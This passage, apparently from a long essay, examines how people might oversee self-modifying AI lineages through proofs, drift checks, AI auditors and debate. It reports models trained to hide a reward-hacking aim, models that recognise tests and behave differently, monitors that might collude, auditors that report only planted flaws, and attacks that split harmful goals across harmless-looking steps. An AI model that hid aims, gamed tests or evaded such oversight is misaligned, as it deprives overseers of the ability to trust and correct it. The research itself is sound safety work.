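A successor trained from scratch is even harder to check. Training starts from new random numbers, so the five-thousandth neuron in one network has no particular relation to the five-thousandth in the other, even if the architecture is the same. Every weight is new, so there is no short list of changes to inspect. The training recipe may differ from the last one by only a few lines, which people can read. But a single line that doubles the reward for brief answers could alter behaviour in thousands of situations, and people couldn't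 tell which ones from reading it.

Researchers can still compare such networks by what they represent. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained an extra network to reconstruct the activity of two different models from one list of features, or recurring patterns. They reserved part of the list for patterns found in only one model. These included a pattern for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen, a Chinese model, and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama.

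The researchers did not have to specify those meaningful differences in advance. However, the method can miss differences, and the case for checking every change depends on finding all the ones that matter. With a fresh successor, the overseers must again inspect a new design, though they have useful hints about where to look.

### Drift that no single change reveals

A system can also change a lot through a series of changes too small to notice. The most direct evidence is in *Your Agent May Misevolve* by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025). They had models train themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks the models had created, and tested the models' responses to harmful requests every ten steps. The responses gradually became less safe, although nothing in the training was meant to cause this.

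In another experiment, an agent's weights did not change. It worked on software problems for three rounds and kept notes on strategies that had helped. With the notes, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked it or given it bad advice. A reviewer reading the notes for errors could easily have approved them all, because the harm came from their effect on the agent.

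Pu and colleagues also cite *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which found that as an agent's library of skills grows, the agent can get worse at finding the right skill and at its tasks. The model was again fixed.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring figures. It tracked a drift index, which combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern, over up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks. The index rose slightly on average, rising in 68 tasks and staying flat or falling in 121, and most of the increase came in the first few cycles. But the model seems to have been revising its answers rather than its code or weights, so the result is weak evidence about redesign. The paper also gives conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that became stable.

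A simple partial remedy for drift is to compare every version with the first one as well as with its parent. Suppose a reviewer compares each version only with its parent and dismisses a one-point fall in the refusal rate as noise. The reviewer could approve 45 such changes in a row, and the rate would fall from 99% to 54%. Comparing each version with the first would reveal the fall long before that, with little extra work. The remedy works only for properties that somebody thought to measure at the start.

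Nobody knows yet how drift behaves over very long lineages. The experiments that Pu and colleagues compare include one with 15 self-edits, one with 100 search rounds and one with only two cycles of retraining.

### How small risks add up

Even very good checking leaves a small chance of error each time, and these chances add up. Suppose one change in ten is harmful and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones. Each change then has a 1% chance of being harmful and getting through. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one harmful change gets through in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If reviewers catch 99% instead, the chance is 0.1% per change and about 10% over 100 changes.

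| Chance that a change is harmful and gets through | Over 10 changes | Over 100 changes | Over 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Making harmful changes rarer helps as much as catching more of them. If only one change in a thousand were harmful, reviewers who caught 90% of harmful changes would have about a 1% chance of missing at least one in 100 changes.

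Reviewers who overlook one kind of flaw will tend to overlook it every time, so real misses will cluster instead of occurring independently. A lineage with no misses is therefore somewhat more likely than the table suggests, but a lineage with one miss will probably have several. If the AI learns which kinds of change its reviewers approve, the chance of missing a flaw in each change will rise over time, and the table will understate the risk.

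The calculation also assumes that any harm comes from a single change, but it may come from a combination. Suppose one change makes an agent save full transcripts to a shared folder to help with debugging. Fifty changes later, another makes the folder public so that other teams can use the agent's tools. Each change is reasonable, but together they publish everybody's transcripts. To catch this, a reviewer of the second change would have to remember the first. Among 100 changes there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far more than anyone would check.

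Attackers can exploit a review that checks each change separately. Pu and colleagues describe EvoBreak, an attack that feeds an agent experiences that would each look harmless to a reviewer but together lead the agent to give harmful responses. Another attack, SkillCascade, splits a harmful objective among several skills that an agent installs together.

Combinations can also fail without an attacker. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) tested agents that had developed together with a written collection of skills. Rewording the skills removed 52 to 93% of their benefit because the agents had come to depend on the exact wording. This hurt performance rather than safety, but a reviewer would probably have approved the rewording at a glance.

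Designers can reduce the number of combinations by building the system from parts that cannot affect each other. Overseers can also inspect the whole system at intervals. In the illustration, each change has a 1% chance of adding an undetected flaw. Suppose that overseers also inspect the whole system after each change, with a 10% chance of finding and removing any given old flaw. The chance that the current version contains a flaw then levels off at about 10%, however many changes there are, instead of climbing towards certainty. Even a weak inspection of the whole system can therefore help a lot when combined with a good check of each change. But it has to look for different things, because a test that missed a flaw the first time will probably miss it again.

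## Proofs that each version keeps the guarantees of the last

Small chances of error add up, so a very long lineage needs checks that almost never fail. To have a 99% chance of getting through a billion changes without a mistake, overseers could be wrong about no more than one change in a hundred billion. No reviewer or test is that reliable, but a correct mathematical proof is, at least about the statement it proves. A machine can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands the program it concerns.

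In *Proof-Carrying Code*, George Necula (1997) described a way to check software from strangers before running it. The person running the program writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, such as "never read memory outside this block". The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker, which is a small program on the receiving computer, confirms that every step of the proof follows from the permitted rules. If any step fails, the supplier's program does not run.

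Finding the proof is hard, and that job falls to the supplier. Checking it is mechanical and doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer fits and the checker rejects it, or the proof still fits and the altered program is also safe. Overseers of a self-modifying AI could treat the AI as the supplier. They would control the specification and the checker, and the AI would have to attach a proof to each successor.

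### The Gödel machine and the chain of proofs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the theoretical design that the Darwin Gödel Machine is named after, combines the supplier and the checker in one system. According to *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's history and prospects, the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own software, what its makers know about its environment, and a utility function, which scores outcomes. A proof searcher then generates programs, each paired with a proof, until it finds a proof that using the paired program to rewrite the software will increase utility. *Gödel Machines* adds that the machine must prove that it is not worth searching any longer for a better rewrite.

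This design doesn't guarantee overseers a proof for every later change, because the machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher. If it can prove that doing without proofs raises utility, it will do without them. Pu and colleagues similarly warn that in present systems, a change to the way a system improves itself may invalidate earlier verification. Overseers who want a proof for every generation therefore have to write that requirement into the specification or keep the checker where the AI cannot edit it.

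No current system requires a proof before modifying itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that builders have replaced proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

Requiring a proof for every new version is attractive because it supports an argument by induction. Suppose people verify that version one meets a specification, and that part of the specification is never to hand over to a successor without a proof that the successor meets the same specification. Version two then comes with such a proof. Whatever is proved is true, so version two meets the specification and will hand over only to a version three that also meets it. The same reasoning applies to every later version.

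People would have to understand only the first version, the specification, and the checker, however many generations followed. If every proof is correct, the risk would not build up with each change, as it does when reviewers make mistakes. But an error in the specification would affect every version.

The argument depends on the claim that whatever has a proof is true. People can accept this about a good proof system, but an AI that uses the system has trouble establishing it.

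### Approving choices that nobody can predict

The trouble starts because the AI that builds a successor can't know what the successor will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* puts this as a general rule, under which a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who knew exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue. But people can become more confident that a program will win even as they become less able to guess its next move. (A reader objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That's true, but the game would be over long before the first move was ready.)

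Whoever approves a more intelligent successor, whether a person or an AI, must therefore approve the design without knowing what the successor will perceive, think or do. A proof can still cover every action the successor might take, without listing them. The natural proof relies on the successor's own standards. The successor acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and what it proves is true, so whatever it does will be safe.

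A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the middle step. Let T be the formal theory in which the AI writes its proofs, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that, for any statement φ, T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only if T also proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it also proves φ. For example, if T proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1, and nobody could trust its proofs. A consistent theory therefore cannot establish that its own proofs are reliable, because it would have to prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ, including false ones.

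The proof of the theorem is short. It uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which Gödel's methods allow one to construct, that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Assume that T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Then, working inside T:

1. If ψ is provable, then "if ψ is provable, then φ" is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
2. If ψ is provable, the fact that it is provable is itself provable, because checking a proof is mechanical.
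3. Together, these steps give "if ψ is provable, then φ is provable".
4. The assumption extends this to "if ψ is provable, then φ".
5. That is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ. It can therefore also prove that ψ is provable.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give φ.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) applied this to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A design "tiles" if an agent with that design would approve a successor with the same safeguards, which would approve another, and so on. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent acts only after proving in T that the action serves its goal, such as keeping the world safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

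1. The agent needs a proof, in T, that building the successor is safe.
2. It cannot list the successor's actions in advance, so it has to reason about all of them at once.
3. It knows from the successor's design that the successor will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.
4. To conclude that the action really is safe, the agent needs "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe", for every action the successor might take.
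5. By Löb's theorem, T proves that only for actions that T can already prove safe. The agent would have to work out in advance that each possible action is safe, which is what it can't do.

So the agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself by this route, although there is nothing wrong with the copy.

The agent can approve a successor that relies on a weaker theory. Suppose T₀ is a basic theory, T₁ is T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, which can trust one that uses T₈. After ten approvals the line reaches T₀, and that agent can't approve any successor that acts on proofs. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ only delays this. Each successor's theory can prove strictly fewer statements than its predecessor's, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, so a process meant to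 improve the agent reduces what it can prove.

People don't face the same obstacle, because they can trust T from outside it. Suppose a permanent checker examines every action and lets through only those with a proof of safety in T. People who trust T know that whatever gets through is safe, no matter which version of the AI proposed it. The AI could then replace its action-proposing component a thousand times without proving anything about the replacements. The obstacle returns if the AI proposes to replace the checker, or to start a program on a computer the checker doesn't control. It then has to prove something about everything the new checker or program will ever do.

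Sceptics with experience of software verification have found the obstacle rather artificial, because an AI can choose a successor that is easy to reason about. It could, for instance, divide the possible states of the world into a few hundred regions, list every move between regions that the successor might cause, and check that none leads into a bad region. The AI doesn't need to trust the successor's proofs in general to do this.

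The reply is that such checks work for a successor whose program the AI understands in detail. Version one cannot examine version one million, which a far more intelligent system will have designed on principles that version one does not know. It can only argue that each version will build safe successors because its predecessor built only safe successors, and Löb's theorem blocks that reasoning. I think the two positions are in effect compatible, since direct checks can preserve the guarantees across many versions as long as each version understands the next one's program in detail.

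Several researchers have looked for ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. It also proposes its own solution, based on assertibility, which is roughly what a reasoner is entitled to assert. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reflect on their own reasoning, and offers two replacements that remain consistent.

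Another approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong noticed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. These results concern idealised agents, and nobody has yet turned them into a procedure for approving a neural network.

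### Certificates that are allowed to be wrong

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system closer to engineering, which accepts a change if tests provide strong enough statistical evidence of improvement. It also limits the total chance of error across all versions. For example, if overseers will accept a 5% chance of ever approving a bad change, they could allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and half as much each time after that, so the total never reaches 5%, however many changes there are.

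The drawback is that the standard keeps rising. By the twentieth change, the error allowance is about one in 21 million, so either the AI needs far more evidence or the test rejects far more good changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) analyses this trade-off for a gate that accepts or rejects changes to a system's parameters. Unless the gate meets both of the paper's conditions, either unsafe changes accumulate or the share of good changes it accepts falls towards zero. The paper's strongest impossibility result covers error allowances that shrink like 1/n² or in a similar way. Wu and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the objective that the tests measure, and it assumes that the tests are valid.

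### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that people sometimes cite to dismiss the whole idea of proving an AI safe. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. This applies to "never deletes a file it shouldn't" but not to "has fewer than 100 lines", which a computer can check easily.

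*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a gate that has to approve real improvements and reject everything else. In the paper's simplest case, a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad if it outputs 0, and the current program outputs 0. The proposed successor runs its own copy of the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is therefore wrong either way, because the successor is no better than the current program if the gate accepts it and a real improvement if the gate rejects it.

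Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help if its error rate must stay below a fixed bound. Hiding the gate from the AI makes the troublesome successor harder to find, but that successor still exists. The result doesn't cover a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues regard this exclusion as a lesson for designers, not a loophole.

Overseers, however, don't need a gate that is right about every program. A gate that rejects everything never approves a bad change, and a more useful one accepts a change only if it comes with a valid proof. Moser and colleagues show that in their setting such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. But the AI needs only one good successor at a time, and it can choose one that it can prove things about. Engineers similarly build bridges from shapes whose strength they can calculate, without needing a method that works for every heap of steel.

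In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses a version of the theorem to show that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next self-modification. He concludes, more pessimistically, that automatic certification can last only for a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving, and that such a system is narrow, not general. He argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs auditing.

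Gumbau Mezquita treats proof-carrying code as a sacrifice, which is fair, since an AI that must prove each change can't make every change it otherwise might. But restricting how a system may change doesn't obviously limit what tasks it can do. A company that accepts only audited accounts can still enter any line of business. How much ability the restriction would remove is an open empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

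He also discusses a proposal by Melo and colleagues (2025) to restrict AI to finite designs that always halt, which people could in principle check exhaustively. In practice, this is infeasible even for small systems, because one with only 300 on-off switches has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof avoids checking each state separately by covering many with one argument, if the design is regular enough for such an argument to exist.

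### Thirteen million lines that nobody had to read

Mathematics now provides the best evidence that people can rely on an argument far too long for them to read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Two months into checking Wiles's first version, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a gap, which took a year to repair.

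In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal model at Anthropic wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language whose checker verifies each step. It took them 11 days and about six billion tokens of output. The result has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. At five seconds a line, a person working full time would need about nine years to read it.

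According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two human projects. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. Prove2Me arranges a project as a tree of statements linked by proofs.

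People had to read very little to trust the result. They needed to know that the goal in Lean really is Fermat's theorem, and a program confirmed that it matches Mathlib's statement. They also had to accept Lean's three standard axioms and trust the checkers. The 29,511 intermediate theorems could be ugly, roundabout or pointless without casting doubt on the final one. Ideally, a proof about an AI would also end in a short statement that its overseers understand, even if they don't understand the very long argument behind it.

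The classification of finite simple groups is a harder test. It lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and the human proof fills about 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments that human readers had missed, most of them minor.

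But the statement is much longer than Fermat's. It includes several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a reader has to know that the definition of each is correct. If a definition were wrong, a computer could confirm every step of a proof of a different theorem. A reader who relies on the computer therefore has to worry much more about the length and difficulty of the statement than about the length of the proof.

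Relying on a proof also requires trusting whatever checks it. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a regress in which every verifier needs another verifier to check it, and the last one is usually a person, whom nobody can verify. Having a verifier check itself does not solve this, since a fault could cause it to report that it has no faults.

In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that it had found a bug in the proof checker Lean. The bug made Lean display a short, invalid proof of the theorem as correct, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A human mathematician is unlikely to hit on such a bug by accident, but an AI that searches hard for anything the checker will accept might well find one, and might not distinguish the resulting proof from a real one.

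The remedy resembles Wheeler's second compiler. Anthropic also ran its proof through two independent external checkers, and a false proof would have to pass all of them. This remedy suits checkers because they can be small enough for several teams to each write one from scratch. A checker also doesn't have to change when the AI does, so the same one can examine the first generation and the fiftieth, and people can spend years looking for its faults.

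### Somebody has to write the specification

A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would meet it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to spot, but a specification for an AI's successor would be far longer, and an AI searching for designs that meet it could find omissions its writers never considered.

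Moser and colleagues give an example in which a lineage goes wrong like this without any bad intent. Suppose a system can solve ten tasks, but too slowly to finish any within the test's time limit, so it scores zero. The first change makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. Its score rises to one, but it can now solve only nine tasks, even given enough time. After five such changes, it scores five and can solve only five tasks. A gate could correctly prove that every change raised the score. Retesting occasionally with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

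Overseers most want proof that the AI has hidden nothing, but there is no agreed way to state this formally. One attempt would be to require the AI to behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. This is easy to formalise if the system learns that it is being observed from a single switch, but an AI can also infer it from the time of day, the style of a question or a file name, and no one can list every such clue.

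A deeper difficulty is that whether something is hidden depends on what the inspectors know and can work out, as well as on the program. One team may miss a property that another finds obvious, so a full specification would need a mathematical description of the inspectors. It's more practical to prove that a system lacks particular things it might hide, such as a channel for sending data outside. A design with that flaw is then very unlikely to pass, but one with a flaw the specification doesn't mention is as likely to pass as a sound design.

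### The case for guaranteed safe AI, and against it

Some researchers still want to base AI safety on proofs. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that this is the only way to control very capable AI. People wouldn't have to understand the AI or its proofs, because the AI would write the proofs and a simple program would check them. Tegmark and Omohundro also hoped that AI could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is far easier to prove things about.

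*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader programme with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a probability instead of a certainty.

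Critics mainly question whether these proofs can guarantee what an AI does in the physical world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols. One can prove that a program never sends a certain command to a motor, but proving that a robot never injures anyone requires an accurate model of the robot, the room and the people in it. For an AI that talks to millions of people, the model would have to predict how they respond to what the AI says, and no such model exists.

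The machine-checked Fermat proof helps the advocates answer the old objection that proofs take too much labour. Klein and colleagues (2009) needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. Now that AI agents can write millions of lines of proof in days, labour is a much weaker excuse for leaving important software unproved. The Fermat proof doesn't answer the objection about world models, because the theorem isn't about the physical world.

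Neural networks are also hard to prove things about, because the most thorough method is to run the network on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so a usable proof has to be far shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how to shorten such proofs, using tiny networks trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They tried 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy, and the shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of how the network worked. Where part of the network had no structure they could describe, they had to assume the worst case, and these assumptions added up to a weak guarantee.

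An AI could have that understanding instead of a human. If it finds a regularity in its successor that makes a short proof possible, the checker will accept the proof even if no person can follow it. But parts of a large network may have no such regularity, in which case there may be no short proof.

Proofs can be useful much sooner if they leave out the neural network. Overseers could assume that the model might output any text, and prove that the surrounding software never lets that text reach the internet, change the checker or start a training run without a signature. This fits Vinge's principle well because it doesn't require predicting what the model will do. The proof would still hold for the fiftieth generation, as long as the software around the model stays the same. But people have to read some of the model's output for it to be of any use, and a proof about files and network connections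 doesn't cover what the text might persuade them to do.

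## Using AI systems to inspect their successors

Nobody has managed to write "has no plans to deceive us" as a formal specification, so inspectors have to look for such plans rather than rely on a proof that there are none. People don't have time to inspect every part of a system, and after enough generations they may no longer be able to find such plans even where they do look. Other AI systems have enough time to do the inspection, and they get better at it with each generation.

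The usual plan is a chain of trust. People inspect a model weak enough for them to understand. If it passes, they use it to inspect a slightly stronger model, then use that one to inspect the next. Nobody has to understand the fiftieth generation as long as each model in the chain can inspect the next. The reasoning is the same as for a chain of proofs, except that each step depends on a model's judgement, which can be wrong.

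An AI system's inspection of its successor is reliable only if the inspector can find flaws in a model stronger than itself and is honest enough to report them. Its errors also have to differ from those of the model it inspects. If both learned from the same data that some shortcut is harmless, the inspector will see the shortcut and approve it. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or collude with them.

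An AI inspector's honesty is easier to check when it reports a flaw, because it can give the prompt that triggers the bad behaviour and people can try it. A report that it found nothing gives people nothing to test, and a lazy or dishonest inspector would write the same report as a good one. Planting flaws to see whether the inspector reports them helps, as it does with human reviewers. But an inspector that can tell planted flaws from real ones could report only the planted ones.

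Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that if the successor will do the next round of inspecting, its overseers also need to know whether they will be able to judge its inspections. A model could be safe to run but so poor at inspecting that the chain of inspections would end with it.

### How far a weaker model can see

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) quantify this chain of oversight in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a contest between a weaker "Guard" and a stronger "Houdini" that tries to evade it, and they study four games. In Mafia, players try to work out which of them are secretly working against the group. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a vulnerability that Houdini has inserted into a program. Wargames is a simulated conflict.

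The researchers had models of different strengths play several games, and related each model's skill at a game to its general ability. Skill stays flat while a model is too weak to play properly, rises as the model improves, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. The researchers used these curves to calculate how well nested oversight, their name for the chain of trust, would work.

In Elo, the chess rating system, a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. Across a 400-point Elo gap in general ability, nested oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates were lower for wider gaps.

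Adding links makes each step smaller, but every link is another chance to fail. Suppose that a Guard facing a gap of g points succeeds with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((g − a)/400)), where a is a head start that the game gives the Guard. If a is 800, the chance that every link holds is as follows:

| Number of equal links | Total gap of 400 points | Total gap of 800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
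| 2 | 94% | 83% |
| 4 | 93% | 88% |
| 8 | 90% | 87% |

A chain with a moderate number of links does much better than a single link across the wide gap, but the best success rate still falls from 94% to 88% when the gap doubles. Without a head start, chaining does not help. Across 400 points, one link succeeds 9% of the time and two links succeed 6% of the time.

The figures are invented, but they suggest where overseers should put their effort. A real inspector can have large advantages that a Mafia player lacks, such as reading the other model's weights, running it a thousand times from the same starting point, and using far more computation on a decision than the other model did. Overseers can also limit the gap by refusing to train a successor that is much stronger than its best inspector. The four games mostly test reading and arguing, so they probably understate what an inspector with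 full access could do. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on a weaker model that only reads what a stronger one writes.

### Searching for a planted aim

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which full access did help. The researchers gave a model a secret aim and asked teams unaware of it to find out what was wrong with the model.

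The aim concerned reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about reward models' biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

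Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its aim. They used interpretability, tricks to make the model reveal the aim, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim.

One team is too few to prove that talking to the model is never enough. The three successful teams were also unusually lucky, because the training data contained documents that described the biases. An AI that planted an aim in its successor would be very unlikely to leave an explanation in the training data. Still, the result supports keeping a full lineage and suggests that an inspector who can only chat with the model is at a serious disadvantage.

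Researchers have since given the same job to AI systems. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI investigator solved this auditing game in 13% of its attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent ran many investigations in parallel and combined their findings. Anthropic's Petri tool, released that October, uses one model to put the model under test through invented scenarios and another to score the transcripts. In December, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open-source copy of the model with the secret aim so that anyone could test an auditor on it, as described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

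Auditing methods can easily overfit to a single test model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 test models, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that the models don't disclose when asked. Some tools that worked well when tested alone did not help an AI investigator that had to choose when to use them and interpret their output. The investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model, although interpretability tools sometimes helped. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and models trained harder not to disclose it were harder to catch. An auditor's score on planted flaws is therefore weak evidence of its ability to find flaws that arose in some other way.

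Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which standard alignment tests, which look for unwanted aims and behaviour, failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. They attribute the failure to two trends. Models are getting better at hiding bad aims, and they increasingly recognise tests and act differently during them.

Passing such tests is therefore no evidence that a model is free of this sort of flaw, and having AI run them ten times as often would not change that. Audits that go beyond the standard tests may do better. Anthropic researchers reported in January 2026, in *Pre-deployment Auditing Can Catch an Overt Saboteur*, that an audit can catch a model that sabotages openly, but overseers most need to catch models that sabotage discreetly.

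### Two arguers and a weak judge

Another way to give the weaker side an advantage is to have two strong models argue against each other, as Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The judge, a person or a weaker model, doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument, because the opposing model has a strong incentive to point it out.

Suppose one model claims that no line of a 10,000-line program opens a network connection, and its opponent disagrees. The first model must then make the same claim about each half of the program. The opponent picks the half it thinks contains such a line, and the first model splits that half in the same way. After at most 14 rounds they are arguing about a single line, which the judge reads. If the original claim was false, an opponent that knows where such a line is will always win.

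Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, suggests that debate between AI systems could greatly extend what a limited judge can check. A judge with limited time and only one arguer can settle questions whose answers have a short proof that the judge can check, a class called NP. With two arguers who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which almost all experts believe to be much larger. PSPACE includes questions like who wins from a given position in certain board games, where a full proof would have to cover every possible reply. A debate follows only one line of play, and each arguer has an incentive to steer it towards the other's mistake.

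Some evidence suggests that debate helps in practice. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Model judges got 76% right and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. But these judges could have understood the story if they had read it, while inspectors of a much stronger successor may lack both the relevant information and the ability to understand it.

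The mathematical result assumes that the honest arguer can find the flaw. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which it can't. Suppose that a model falsely claims that a very large number has no factors apart from 1 and itself. It divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that each is empty. The opponent can quickly test whether the number has such a factor, but finding the factor can be enormously harder. The opponent therefore knows that one of the 100 claims is false but not which one, and a guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

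The judge could decide to believe an opponent who insists that there is an error somewhere. But then a dishonest opponent could defeat any correct argument by insisting on the same thing. (In this example the opponent could explain the quick test instead. For a claim about an AI's aims, there may be no such test to explain.)

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. A second model, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability rather than having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a probability it disputes and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

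In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99% chance of being empty. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong. The prover therefore can no longer win by making an argument so tangled that nobody can find the flaw.

The proposal works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. If the number really had no other factors, an estimator could still give each range 99% when the correct figure is 100%, and the judge would barely notice the difference. But if the ranges were independent, 100 probabilities of 99% would give the conclusion only a 37% chance of being true, so a correct claim could lose.

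The claim that nothing in a network is dangerous resembles the claim about factors. It depends on a great many smaller claims all being true, so one bad component makes it false. An argument built from a few separate lines of evidence, each nearly sufficient alone, would be more stable. Designers who want their successors inspected by debate would have to make such arguments possible.

### Errors that no inspector notices

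Irving also argues, with Bowkis and colleagues, that automating alignment research could fail even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as their developers intend. In the plan they examine, copies of one generation of AI do most of this research on the next and help produce an overall estimate of whether the new generation is safe. The danger is that the estimate looks convincing but is wrong.

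Some of the work, such as code for an experiment, is easy to check, but conclusions about what the experiment implies for a future, stronger model are hard to check, and human judgement about them may be systematically wrong. Models trained on people's approval will learn to produce research that people approve of, so the remaining errors will be concentrated where people don't look. AI systems also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that tests whether a model will scheme and names the file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model that it is being tested for scheming.

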